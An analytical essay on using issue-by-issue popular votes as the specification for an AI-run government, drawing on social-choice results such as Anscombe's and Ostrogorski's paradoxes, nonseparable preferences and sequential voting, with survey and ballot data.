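# Popular votes on separate policy questions as instructions for an AI-run government

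## The proposal and the five premises it rests on

A specification states what an AI system should pursue and respect, and people judge the system's conduct against it. The companies that develop AI systems now write these specifications. If AI systems came to do much of the work of government, the public could supply the specification instead. Citizens would vote yes or no on separate policy proposals, and the list of results would be the specification. The implementing system, meaning the AI system or systems that turn vote results into government action, would work from that list.

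The specifications that exist today are long documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour, which staff use to train and test models. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a "detailed description of Anthropic's intentions" for the values and behaviour of its model, Claude. OpenAI argues that more capable models still need such a text. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, which has objective standards of success, but it does not settle which of two conflicting values should give way, so somebody has to decide that and write the decision down where others can dispute it.

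Public votes appeal to people who object to who makes the decisions about AI now. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) write in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of decision-makers typically make the consequential choices in AI development. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) cites a Stanford University finding that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, notes that Claude's constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of the businesses that deploy the model, and the businesses' instructions above those of users.

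The companies concede part of the point. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, begins, "No single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave." The participants ranked alternative answers to sensitive requests, and their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of a model applying the Model Spec. Where the rankings differed, OpenAI treated the participants' views as advice, adopting some of the resulting changes, deferring others and setting the rest aside.

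Letting elected officials write the instructions would not satisfy everyone either. The economist John Matsusaka (2025) lists familiar reasons why officials may fail to represent their voters, including dependence on campaign money and district lines that favour one party. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both the AI laboratories and national governments. Its members could discuss one decision in light of another, which millions of people voting on separate questions cannot do.

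### The voting model

There are n voters and m questions, and each voter answers every question yes or no on a single ballot. A yes counts as +1 and a no as −1, and v(i, j) is voter i's answer to question j. The result on question j is yes if the sum v(1, j) + v(2, j) + … + v(n, j) is above zero and no if it is below. An odd number of voters rules out ties. This rule is called issue-by-issue majority. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, use the same set-up and call the rule the most natural way to combine the votes.

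Five voters in an imaginary city might answer three questions as follows.

| | Make buses free? | Raise the sales tax? | Build a hospital wing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Voter 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 |

The winning combination is the full list of outcomes, which here is yes, no, yes. The city gets free buses and a hospital wing, and its sales tax stays where it is. Three questions allow eight combinations, and m questions allow 2 to the power m, so a ballot with twenty questions has 1,048,576. Issue-by-issue majority selects one of these, although nobody has voted on a combination as a whole.

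### How it differs from elections, ratings and constitutions

In an election, each voter chooses among candidates who each hold positions on many questions. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) points out in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that this bundling spares voters the work of judging every proposal. Once in office, the winner bargains and can give up one promise to keep another. Under the proposal, people vote on each question separately, and the AI acts on the results with no officeholder in between.

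Developers already use a kind of voting when they train models on human judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers fit a scoring function to these marks and then adjust the model to produce high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data and a score free to take any value for each answer, this method ranks answers in the same order as a voting method called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer drawn at random from the candidates. A broadly acceptable answer can therefore rank first even when a majority prefers some other answer in a direct comparison. Raters also judge particular replies, which the scoring function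 then extends to requests that no rater saw, whereas a citizen who votes on free buses judges the policy itself, under a rule that everyone knows beforehand.

A written constitution for a model contains more than instructions. In the Model Spec, OpenAI assigns each instruction a level of authority, so that the higher one prevails when two conflict, and adds rubrics and worked examples for doubtful cases. A series of yes-or-no votes provides no ranking or examples, but it would add public authorship. An essay in Lawfare objects to Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" on this ground, arguing that a political constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, whereas Anthropic wrote its document mainly for the model to read.

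### Who has proposed something like it

The best-known similar proposal comes from the physicist César Hidalgo, in *Augmented Democracy*, a set of questions and answers that accompanies his 2018 TED talk. "Politicians nowadays are packages," Hidalgo told the audience, and he suggested a senate of software agents, one for each citizen. Users would supply questionnaires, reading habits and other data, and choose a prediction algorithm from an open market. Each user's "digital twin" would then predict their vote on every bill before the legislature. Users could correct it, leave it on autopilot, or set it to ask them every time.

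Hidalgo added the software because he thought plain direct democracy would fail by demanding more attention than citizens could give. The 114th US Congress considered more than 6,000 bills in the House and more than 3,000 in the Senate. In Madrid, where residents could vote on how to spend tens of millions of euros of public investment, Hidalgo reports that only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. He proposed unofficial, non-binding trials in which professional politicians would at first keep writing the bills, and he said he did not want to replace existing democracy. Later researchers continued work on the twins, and Gudiño-Rosero tested in a Brazilian experiment how well language models predict people's policy choices.

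In *December's Reimagining Democracy Workshop* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier raised an idea closer to an AI-run government. He asked whether citizens should vote for ideas and goals and "leave the details to the computers", but added that technological solutionism regularly fails.

*LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, proposes replacing yes-or-no questions with citizens' descriptions of their concerns in their own words. A large language model would merge these into a "Collective Views" document to guide legislation. One commenter replied that officials need room for quiet dealmaking when their constituents' stated preferences are inconsistent. Another thought people can reliably tell whether they are well fed but are poor at judging which steps would feed them better. The post's author largely accepted this second objection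 and suggested that the system separate a complaint such as "My cost of living is too high" from the accompanying demand for lower taxes.

Other versions give the public even less power. *Tackling Moloch*, also on LessWrong, originally described public votes with digital twins, but the wording changed in response to a reader's remark that a vote which enacts nothing is an opinion poll. A contribution to the Canton of Geneva's *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?* describes hypothetical leaders who test new policies on citizens' digital twins before proposing them.

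*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing such plans. At level 0, an authority decides alone. At level 1, a democratic process informs the authority. At level 2, the process's decision takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3, the decision binds, "assuming feasibility". Higher levels let the process start itself and eventually govern its own rules. Hidalgo's trials and the Geneva idea would reach level 1 at most. A winning combination that serves as a government's specification needs level 3 or above, and no opinion poll has had that much authority.

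### The strongest reasons for it

The most developed argument concerns unbundling, or letting people vote on each issue separately. Suppose 100 voters care mainly about taxes, and 55 want low taxes while 45 want high taxes. All 45 who want high taxes and 25 of the others also want to ban fishing in a local lake. One party offers low taxes and no ban, and its rival offers high taxes and a ban. Everyone chooses a party based on taxes, so the low-tax party wins 55 to 45 and the lake stays open to fishing, even though 70 voters want the ban. A separate vote on the lake would pass the ban 70 to 30 without changing the tax policy.

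*Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) gave this argument its theoretical form. It identifies three reasons why competition between candidates may fail to bring policy on a specific issue into line with what citizens want. All three depend on citizens having a single vote for someone who will decide many issues. Citizens' initiatives let voters put a law on the ballot themselves and so decide that issue separately. Besley and Coate attach important caveats to this argument.

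Twenty-six American states also allow citizens to petition for a vote on a new law or on the repeal of an existing one. Matsusaka interprets the evidence as showing that such votes bring policy closer to what the public wants, especially where special interests have influence in the legislature. He also reports evidence that citizens regard decisions made this way as more legitimate. The evidence linking these votes to greater trust in government is weaker, because it mostly compares places that may differ in other ways, such as political culture. None of this evidence comes from a government without a legislature or human administrators. Matsusaka counts the separation of powers among the safeguards for minorities, because voters can pass laws but do not administer them. An AI system bound to implement the winning combination of policies would weaken that safeguard unless some other body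 could refuse to carry out a result.

A simpler argument is that the votes treat people equally, since every ballot has the same weight on every question. Participants in OpenAI's survey, by contrast, had to read English, and the company chose the prompts they saw. The argument covers only part of the process, because equal ballots do not by themselves give people an equal say in which questions are put to a vote.

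The votes also leave a public record, so anyone can recount them and compare the totals with what the implementing system did. OpenAI similarly says of its own document that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Vote totals are shorter and harder to slant than a company's prose, and this may be the scheme's most solid advantage. How much a critic could prove from the totals depends on how much each result settles about what the system should do.

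### The five premises

These reasons support holding votes on separate questions, but the claim that the results can serve as a specification needs five further premises. The first two concern whether the list of results reflects what the public wants, and the other three concern whether a system could implement it.

1. Each result shows what a majority wants on that question. In the imaginary city, three voters out of five want free buses. They need not have studied the measure: Matsusaka argues that voters can follow their interests by relying on endorsements, as when someone who cares about forests looks to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, for guidance on a forestry measure. But their answers do have to be about the buses, and not a guess at how the tax vote will turn out.

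2. The results taken together are what the public wants. Counting question by question keeps the column totals and discards the information about which answers came from the same person. Only voter 1 in the table chose yes, no, yes. If three voters had chosen exactly that list and the other two its opposite, every total would have been the same, and a majority would have backed the whole combination. The results alone do not distinguish the two cities.

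3. The results can all be carried out together. Results are consistent if logic, law and the facts allow this. Free buses and a hospital wing are compatible in principle, unless, say, the only site for the wing is the bus depot.

4. The results can be paid for. Approved spending has to stay within revenue and permitted borrowing, which is the budget constraint. The voters in the table approved two expensive projects and refused the one tax on offer, so everything depends on what the city already has in the bank or can borrow.

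5. Each result tells the implementing system what to do. A vote result supposedly gives a mandate, that is, an instruction together with the authority to carry it out. "Make buses free" does not settle when, on which routes, or whether visitors ride free as well. The refusal of a higher sales tax is harder to read. It could be an objection to that one tax, in which case a property tax remains open, or an objection to paying more tax of any kind.

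## When a voter's answer to one question depends on another

According to premise 1, each result shows what a majority wants on that question. This assumes that each voter prefers the same answer to a question however the other questions are decided. Economists call such preferences separable.

Many reasonable people have preferences that are not separable. For example, a voter who lives in a valley might have to vote on two proposals, a new rail line and a new road. She wants one fast connection to the coast, preferably by rail, and thinks that two would ruin the valley. She therefore ranks the rail line alone first, then the road alone, then neither, then both. If the road proposal fails, she wants the rail line, and if it passes, she does not. She has to guess how the road vote will go before she can decide how to vote on the rail line. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility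 Problem* (Bjorkman, Gravelle and Hodge, 2018) mentions a voter who supports a higher property tax only if a proposal to improve the roads also passes.

A question is separable for a voter if they prefer the same answer to it under every possible combination of outcomes on the other questions. Sometimes a voter's answer to one question depends on the outcome of another, but not the reverse. For example, a neighbour might rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as rail alone, both, road alone and neither. This neighbour wants the rail line whether or not the road is built, but wants the road only if the rail line is not built.

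Premise 1 is well supported when every voter's preferences are separable. *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter on referendums, states two theorems for that case. The first is that no voter can guarantee a better outcome by voting against their real opinion. The second is that if some combination would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, issue-by-issue majority voting selects it. But a single voter whose preferences are not separable can stop that combination from winning. Suppose one voter wants only the rail line, another wants only the road, and each would rather have neither project than both. A third voter wants both projects or, failing that, neither. Rail and road each pass by 2 to 1, although "neither" would have beaten every other combination by 2 to 1 in a head-to-head vote.

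Premise 2, about the results taken together, can fail even when all voters have separable preferences. *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Lang and Xia, 2016) reproduces an example with three such voters in which the winning combination is yes, yes, no, but all three voters prefer no, no, yes.

### A result that every voter ranks last

When voters' preferences are not separable, the outcome can be even worse. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, showed that deciding each question by majority vote can select the combination that every voter ranks last, even with only three voters and three questions.

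A hypothetical city has three road bridges, North, Middle and South, and a ballot asks whether to close each one to cars. Ana, Ben and Cleo each want two car-free bridges but disagree about which one should stay open. None of them wants to close all three, because nobody could then drive across the river. Their full rankings, which match an example in the textbook chapter, are below, with Y for yes and N for no in the order North, Middle, South.

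| Voter | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth to seventh | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | YYN | YNY | NYY | YNN, NYN, NNY, NNN | YYY |
| Ben | YNY | YYN | NYY | YNN, NYN, NNY, NNN | YYY |
| Cleo | NYY | YNY | YYN | YNN, NYN, NNY, NNN | YYY |

Each votes for their first choice. Ana and Ben vote to close North, Ana and Cleo vote to close Middle, and Ben and Cleo vote to close South. Every question passes by 2 to 1, so the winning combination is YYY and the city has no bridge for cars. A hundred thousand voters of each type would produce the same result.

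When there are only two questions and people vote for their favourite combination, the result cannot be everyone's last choice. If both proposals pass, the two majorities require more yes votes than there are voters, so at least one person voted yes twice and likes that combination best. The result can still be the last choice of everyone else. Lang and Xia describe a town voting on a swimming pool and a tennis court. Nearly half the voters want only the pool, an equal number want only the court, and all of them rank having both last. A single voter wants both, which gives each proposal a majority, so the town builds both.

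The bridge ballots don't record how each voter's preference about one bridge depends on what happens to the other two. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo had kept their first choices but had separable preferences, and each only mildly wanted to keep their chosen bridge open. YYY could then have been everyone's second choice, and they would have cast the same ballots. An implementing system therefore could not tell from the ballots whether closing all three bridges was everyone's second choice or everyone's last. Asking one more question, such as "Should North close if Middle and South do?", would have settled this, since the actual voters would all have answered no.

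A ballot also doesn't show how its voter expected the other questions to turn out. Lang and Xia call voters "optimistic" if they answer each question as though the others will go their way, as Ana, Ben and Cleo did. If three reforms work only as a set, a voter might rank the combinations, from best to worst, YYY, NNN, NNY, NYN, YNN, YYN, YNY, NYY. This voter wants each reform to pass only if the other two pass, which is one of the four possible results for those two. A cautious voter with this ranking might vote no three times, even though their favourite outcome is three yeses.

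### How common such preferences are

Mathematicians counting separable rankings usually apply a stricter test, under which a voter's ranking of outcomes on any group of questions must also stay the same whatever happens on the rest. The textbook chapter explains that few rankings pass because those that do must be symmetrical. The last combination reverses every answer in the first, the second-to-last reverses the second, and so on, so the top half of the list determines the bottom half. Two questions allow 24 rankings, of which 8 are separable. Three questions allow 40,320, of which 384 are symmetrical and only 96 are separable. With four questions, only one ranking in 2,027,025 is symmetrical.

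Lang and Xia cite Bradley, Hodge and Kilgour (2005) for the general finding that only a very small share of possible rankings are separable. In *Classifying interdependence in multidimensional binary preferences*, Hodge and TerHaar (2008) proved that, as the number of questions grows, a random ranking becomes almost certain to be completely nonseparable, meaning that no question or smaller group of questions is independent of the others.

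These counts reveal little about real voters, because they give equal weight to every ranking, however odd. With two questions, the answer to a given question depends on the other in half of all possible rankings, whether the ballot pairs taxes with schools or taxes with the design of the flag. The same caution applies to the simulations in *How Does Separability Affect The Desirability Of Referendum Election Outcomes?* (Hodge and Schwallier 2006), which produced highly undesirable outcomes in randomly generated elections as well as in contrived ones. Bad outcomes therefore do not require a carefully built example, but the simulations do not measure how often they occur in actual referendums.

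*A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (Lacy 2001) reports a telephone survey of randomly selected residents of Franklin County, Ohio. On a wide range of issues, much of the sample had nonseparable preferences, meaning that their answer to one question depended on the outcome of another. Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes that carries a warning not to rely on it, gives the article's figures for party control of Congress and the presidency. 40 percent of people wanted Republicans to control Congress whoever held the presidency, and 23 percent wanted Democrats to. Another 18 percent wanted different parties to control the two, and 19 percent wanted the same party to control both. The preferences of these last two groups, 37 percent in total, were nonseparable.

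Lacy's theory also predicts that question order will affect the answers of people with such preferences, because they still have one issue in mind when they answer the next question. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) describes two survey experiments that supported this prediction. Nonseparable preferences explained the effects of question order, while respondents' political knowledge, party and ideology did not. The order of questions on a ballot might therefore affect the results even when everyone votes on a single day.

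The most detailed numbers come from a 2004 survey of US citizens. *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections* (Lacy and Niou, 2013) analyses the results. Respondents said how much they wanted taxes to rise or fall, on a seven-step scale. They answered once assuming the government would cut education spending by 25 percent, and again assuming it would raise education spending by 25 percent. Anyone whose two answers differed had nonseparable preferences on taxes. The survey covered twelve issues this way, with about 620 respondents for most and about 450 for the two on guns.

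| Issue | Assumption varied | Share whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Education spending | 53.9% |
| Education spending | Taxes | 50.4% |
| Medicare spending | Defence spending | 36.1% |
| Immigration | National health care | 24.8% |
| Free trade | Privatising Social Security | 23.5% |
| National health care | Immigration | 18.1% |
| Same-sex marriage | Same-sex adoption | 4.6% |
| Background checks for gun owners | Assault weapons ban | 3.2% |

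Some of these changes are probably noise, because a person who answers carelessly twice will often give two different answers. A small change, such as from "up a little" to "up somewhat", also would not turn a yes into a no. But careless answers should change in both directions about equally, and the tax answers changed mostly in one: 46.7 percent of respondents wanted taxes to move in the same direction as education spending, and 7.2 percent wanted the opposite. The Medicare figure is harder to interpret because it divides almost evenly between the two directions. The survey also missed some dependence because it paired each issue with only one other.

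Premise 1 therefore looks fairly safe for background checks but weak for taxes and spending, which take up much of any government's business. Cost is an obvious reason, and *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) shows mathematically how concern about it can make preferences nonseparable. Lacy and Niou also found that, on most issues, ideological moderates were more likely than others to have nonseparable preferences. On taxes, 59.5 percent of moderates had them, compared with 48.5 percent of everyone else. Moderates may well decide a close vote, so the least dependable answers could determine the result.

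Evidence from outside the United States is less direct. Stoetzer and Zittlau, in *Multidimensional spatial voting with non-separable preferences*, fitted a statistical model to people's choices in Dutch, American and German elections and found that preferences on economic and socio-cultural issues were nonseparable. Their model assumes that all voters in an election weigh the issues in the same way, so it cannot show what share of voters have such preferences.

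### Voting in sequence

The main remedy is to vote on one question at a time and announce each result before the next vote. Suppose the city with three bridges asks about North, then Middle, then South, and everyone votes in line with their favourite of the combinations still possible. Ana and Ben vote to close North, as before. This rules out Cleo's first choice, NYY. Her best remaining combination is YNY, so she joins Ben in voting to keep Middle open. All three then vote to close South. The result, YNY, is Ben's first choice and the second choice of the other two, and it would beat every other combination head to head.

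If the city starts with Middle instead, Ana and Cleo vote to close it. Ben then settles for YYN and votes with Ana to close North. Finally, everyone votes to keep South open. Ana gets her first choice, although Ben and Cleo both prefer YNY. An official who knew the three rankings could have arranged this by putting Middle first on the timetable. The implementing system would have the same power if it drew up the timetable.

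No voting order closes all three bridges, because the last vote is a choice between two known, complete combinations. The textbook chapter makes this point more generally, for cases where people vote on all the questions but one, learn the results, and then vote on the last. If everyone votes sincerely, the outcome cannot be every voter's last choice, and no majority will prefer the outcome that a single day of voting would have produced.

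Sequential voting also suits cases in which each voter's answer depends only on earlier questions. For instance, the owners of flats in a building usually decide whether to install a lift before they decide minor matters. But someone has to find an order that suits every voter, and there may not be one. If one voter wants the road only without the rail line, and another wants the rail line only without the road, they need the questions in opposite orders.

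Learning one result before voting on the rest can even leave voters worse off. In another example from the textbook chapter, three voters have the first choices YNY, YYN and NYY. If they vote on all three proposals on the same day, all three pass, and everyone finds YYY tolerable. Suppose instead that they vote on the first proposal alone, and then on the other two together. The first proposal passes. The third voter, whose second choice is YNN, now wants both remaining proposals to fail. The first voter wants only the third proposal to pass, and the second voter wants only the second, so both fail by 2 to 1. The result is YNN, the last choice of the first two voters.

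So far everyone has voted sincerely. In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) studied voters who know one another's preferences and look ahead. In their opening example, three residents vote on a swimming pool and then on a tennis court. The first resident wants both but would choose the court if there could be only one. The second resident's first choice is the pool alone, and the third's is the court alone. If all three vote sincerely, the pool passes, and the two residents who do not want both facilities then reject the court. The resident who wants both foresees this and votes against the pool, so the pool fails and the court then passes. A majority has voted against the pool, even though two of the three residents wanted it whether or not the court was built.

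Xia and colleagues also proved that when people vote strategically on one question at a time, they can select a combination near the bottom of every voter's ranking. With p questions and at least 2p² + 1 voters, there are rankings for which no voter places the winner higher than about p/2 + 2 from the bottom, and all voters prefer the same 2^p − p(p + 1)/2 combinations to it. For ten questions and 201 voters, this means the winner is at best seventh from the bottom of anyone's list of 1,024 combinations, and everyone prefers the same 969 combinations to it. They also proved that for some sets of rankings, the winner is near the bottom of every list regardless of the order of the questions.

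These are worst cases, and the theorems do not show how often similar failures would happen. The theorems also assume that voters know one another's rankings, which millions of citizens would not. In an earlier version of the paper, Xia and colleagues reply that full knowledge is a special case of partial knowledge, so a theory of less informed voters would have to allow for the same failures. This is logically correct, but it does not show whether the failures are likely. Separable preferences rule out some of them, but if voters have separable preferences, there is no need to vote on the questions in sequence.

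Lacy and Niou reached a more favourable conclusion in 2000. They found that voting on questions in sequence prevents the worst outcomes, meaning combinations of results that would lose to every other combination head to head or that every voter ranks last. Vote trading, in which one voter supports another's project in return for support on their own, also prevents these outcomes. *A problem with referendums* adds that both practices are easier in legislatures than in referendums. A government that took its instructions directly from referendums would lose that advantage unless it gave voters some other way to bargain.

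Voting on twenty questions in sequence could also require twenty rounds. The textbook chapter describes a less burdensome method called iterative voting. People see running totals and may change their answers for a set period, such as a week. In computer simulations, this often produced better results than ordinary simultaneous voting and very rarely worse ones, but according to the chapter, no referendum is known to have been decided this way.

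### Ballots that record conditions

People could instead vote on whole combinations. With three bridges this is easy, since the ballot has eight lines and nobody would choose YYY. But each added question doubles the number of lines, because every existing combination can include a yes or a no on the new question. California voters faced 28 statewide proposals in 1990, enough for more than 268 million combinations.

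Lang and Xia think that people could rank all the combinations for up to four or five questions. Asking for only a first choice is less work, but the votes may then scatter. With ten questions and 100 voters, there are ten times as many combinations as voters, and there could easily be no combination with more than one vote. Officials could instead put a short list of combinations on the ballot, but whoever drew up the list would have a great deal of power.

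A contingent ballot asks voters to answer a question separately for each possible result of the questions before it. For the valley it would have three lines: Should the rail line go ahead? If it does, should the road go ahead? If it does not, should the road go ahead? This collects the same information as a two-stage vote in one day of voting. But each further question needs a line for every possible set of earlier results, so three questions need seven lines and twenty need 1,048,575.

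Computer scientists have developed more compact formats. In a conditional preference network, or CP-net, a voter lists which other questions affect their answer to each question, then gives an answer for each case. The neighbour who sees the road as a substitute would answer yes to the rail line, and would answer no to the road if the rail line is built and yes if it isn't. If each of twenty questions depended on at most one other, a voter would need to give no more than forty short answers. The format saves no work for a voter whose answer to each question depends on all the others.

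A CP-net compares only combinations that differ on a single question. The voter in the valley could state that she wants the rail line only without the road, and the road only without the rail line, but not that she prefers rail alone to road alone. As a result, adding up the votes may not produce a winner. Suppose one voter never wants the rail line and wants the road only if there is no line, another never wants the road and wants the line only if there is no road, and a third wants both in any case. If each votes for their favourite combination on an ordinary ballot, both projects pass by 2 to 1. On conditional ballots, a majority wants each project if the other isn't built and opposes it if the other is. That rules out building both or neither, but the ballots don't show whether voters prefer rail alone or road alone.

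## Winning combinations that few or no voters chose

Premise 2, that the results taken together are what the public wants, can be false even when voters' preferences are separable. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) showed that the winning combination can be the one with the fewest votes.

Suppose the 13 residents of a small town vote on whether to build a library, a theatre and a skating rink. The ballots below show their votes in that order, with Y for yes and N for no.

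| Ballot | Buildings wanted | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| YYY | All three | 1 |
| YYN | Library and theatre | 1 |
| YNY | Library and rink | 1 |
| NYY | Theatre and rink | 1 |
| YNN | Library only | 3 |
| NYN | Theatre only | 3 |
| NNY | Rink only | 3 |
| NNN | None | 0 |

The library, the theatre and the rink each lose by 7 votes to 6. The winning combination is NNN, so the town builds nothing, although all 13 residents wanted at least one of the buildings.

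A different majority voted against each building. Nine residents voted no twice and three voted no once, which accounts for all 21 no votes. Brams and colleagues call such support incoherent because it comes from people who agree with parts of the list, and nobody chose all of it.

The number of questions affects how badly the winning combination can do. With two questions, it can come no lower than third out of four. For example, if one voter chooses YY, two choose YN and two choose NY, both proposals pass by 3 to 2 and YY wins with a single supporter. With four questions, the most popular combination can be the opposite of the winner. Suppose YYYN, YYNY, YNYY and NYYY have two supporters each, and NNNN has three. All four proposals pass by 6 to 5, so YYYY wins with no supporters, although NNNN has the most.

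### What real ballots show

The 28 propositions on California's November 1990 ballot ranged from child care to term limits. Brams and colleagues analysed the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County. Counting only that county's votes, 11 propositions passed and 17 failed, and none of the voters had chosen that exact combination of results.

| Choice on the 28 propositions | Rank | Share of voters | Approximate number |
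|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain on all | 1st | 1.75% | 31,500 |
| No on all | 2nd | 1.72% | 31,000 |
| The *Los Angeles Times* recommendations | 5th | 0.29% | 5,200 |
| Yes on all | 9th | 0.20% | 3,600 |
| The winning combination | – | 0% | 0 |

The researchers acknowledge that it is not very surprising that no voter agreed with all 28 results. With so many questions, fewer than two million voters must leave over 99 percent of the possible combinations unused. Between 7.1 and 16.3 percent of voters also skipped each proposition, and anyone who skipped even one could not match the full list. If every voter had a 60 percent chance of agreeing with each result, independently of the others, only about one in 1.6 million would agree with all 28. A winning combination that nobody chose is therefore close to the normal outcome on a ballot this long. Adopting the most popular list instead would hardly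 help, because only 1.72 percent of voters chose it, and it would have defeated every proposition.

Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot provide a better test, because they allow only eight combinations. The winning combination was YNY (yes, no, yes), which came fifth among voters' choices, with less than 6 percent. YYY had 26 percent and NNN had 25 percent. Brams and colleagues call the result a hodgepodge, favourable to the environment on two bonds and unfavourable on the third, though a voter who thought the second bond was poor value could have chosen it consistently. When the researchers counted votes for whole combinations, two ways of allowing for abstentions produced different winners.

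Legislatures provide a few more cases. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed President Clinton's budget in August and the North American Free Trade Agreement in November. Only 18 percent of members voted for both, while 36 percent supported only the trade agreement, 32 percent only the budget, and 14 percent neither. No Republicans voted for the budget, but three-quarters voted for the trade agreement, as did 40 percent of Democrats. In 1932 the House voted on three changes to a revenue bill, passing the first and third and rejecting the second. Only 38 members voted for that combination, which ranked fifth out of eight, while 85 voted for all three changes.

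These cases show that the problem occurs in real votes, but they are too few to show how often. *Cast vote records* (2024) presents a database of voting machines' electronic records of individual ballots from the 2020 US election. Researchers can use such records to see how the same people voted on candidates and on referendums, so they could repeat the Los Angeles analysis elsewhere.

### A majority that loses on most questions

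The number of people who chose the winning combination is a poor measure of how many it satisfies. In the town of 13, nobody voted for NNN, yet nine residents got the result they wanted on two of the three questions. The reverse can also happen, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976. In the following example from Baharav and colleagues, the winning combination is the most popular one, but most voters lose on most questions.

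| Voter | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Result | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | |

Voters 4 and 5 win on all three questions. Each of the other three voters agrees with them on one question and loses on the other two. If officials then held a final vote between YYY and NNN, and everyone chose the list closer to their own answers, NNN would win 3 to 2. This result, known as Anscombe's paradox, is a more serious problem for premise 2 than a winning combination that no voter chose, because a majority would vote to reverse the entire specification.

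In Ostrogorski's paradox, a party wins an election even though its rival has the more popular position on most issues. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi 2018) gives an example in which three voters choose between the Mountain Party and the Plain Party. Each voter supports the party they agree with on at least two of three issues. Voter 1 agrees with Mountain on economic policy only, voter 2 agrees with it on foreign policy only, and voter 3 agrees with it on both. All three prefer Plain's social policy. Plain wins by 2 to 1, although a majority prefers Mountain's economic and foreign policies. Separate votes on the issues would have given every voter at least two of the results they wanted. Here the party election causes the problem, so the example supports the argument for unbundling.

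In *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité aux paradoxes d'Anscombe et d'Ostrogorski*, Mbih and Valeu (2016) calculated how often the two paradoxes would occur if every way of dividing the electorate among the possible ballots were equally likely. With three questions and a very large electorate, Anscombe's paradox occurs in about 3.1 percent of cases and Ostrogorski's in about 17.2 percent. Among ballots with an odd number of questions, longer ones produce Anscombe's paradox less often. In simulations with 99 voters, it occurred in 1.8 percent of cases with five questions and 0.16 percent with eleven. These figures suggest that Anscombe's paradox, the more damaging of the two, is unusual, but real opinions do not follow the assumed distribution. Parties, newspapers and shared interests lead people to answer in similar patterns, which could make the paradox more or less common.

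### Limits on the damage

Anscombe's paradox, in which a majority of voters each lose on most questions, cannot occur if the winning sides contain on average at least three-quarters of the voters (Wagner 1983, *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*).

The proof only requires counting. Suppose 100 people vote on 20 questions, giving 2,000 answers. If the winning sides average 75 percent, 500 answers are on a losing side. For a majority to lose on most questions, at least 51 people would each have to lose at least 11 times. That would take at least 561 losing answers, but there are only 500.

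The same reasoning gives a general rule, which Wagner published in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984). For any two fractions α and β, if the winning sides contain on average at least 1 − αβ of the voters, then at most a fraction β of voters can lose on more than a fraction α of the questions. Setting both fractions to one half gives the three-fourths rule. With α at one half and β at one fifth, an average majority of 90 percent guarantees that at most a fifth of voters lose on most questions.

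An implementing system could apply these rules to the published totals without seeing individual ballots. But the rules offer no assurance when votes are close. If the average majority is below 75 percent, the totals cannot show whether the paradox has occurred. In the five-voter example, the average is 60 percent.

Other guarantees require data from individual ballots. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, cite a proof that the paradox cannot occur if every two voters disagree on fewer than about 41.4 percent of the questions. A large electorate is unlikely to meet this condition. In Los Angeles County, thousands of people voted yes on all 28 propositions and tens of thousands voted no on all of them, so some pairs of voters disagreed on every proposition.

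A third guarantee applies when the questions fit on a single political scale. This means that officials can put the questions in a line, reversing the wording of some if needed, so that each voter says yes to an unbroken run of questions starting at one end or the other. No other combination can then beat the winning one head to head, provided that all voters attach the same importance to each question. Baharav and colleagues give a fast way to check a set of ballots for this pattern, and show that randomly generated ballots almost never have it when there are many voters and questions.

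Even when a majority opposes the winning combination, at least one combination that follows the majority on about half of the questions would survive a final vote. Suppose voters support a combination that matches their answers on more than half of the questions, oppose one that matches on fewer than half, and abstain if it matches on exactly half. If a majority opposes a combination, a majority must then support its opposite, which reverses every answer. With 21 questions, officials could take a combination that follows the majority on 11. Either it or its opposite, which follows the majority on the other 10, would survive a final vote.

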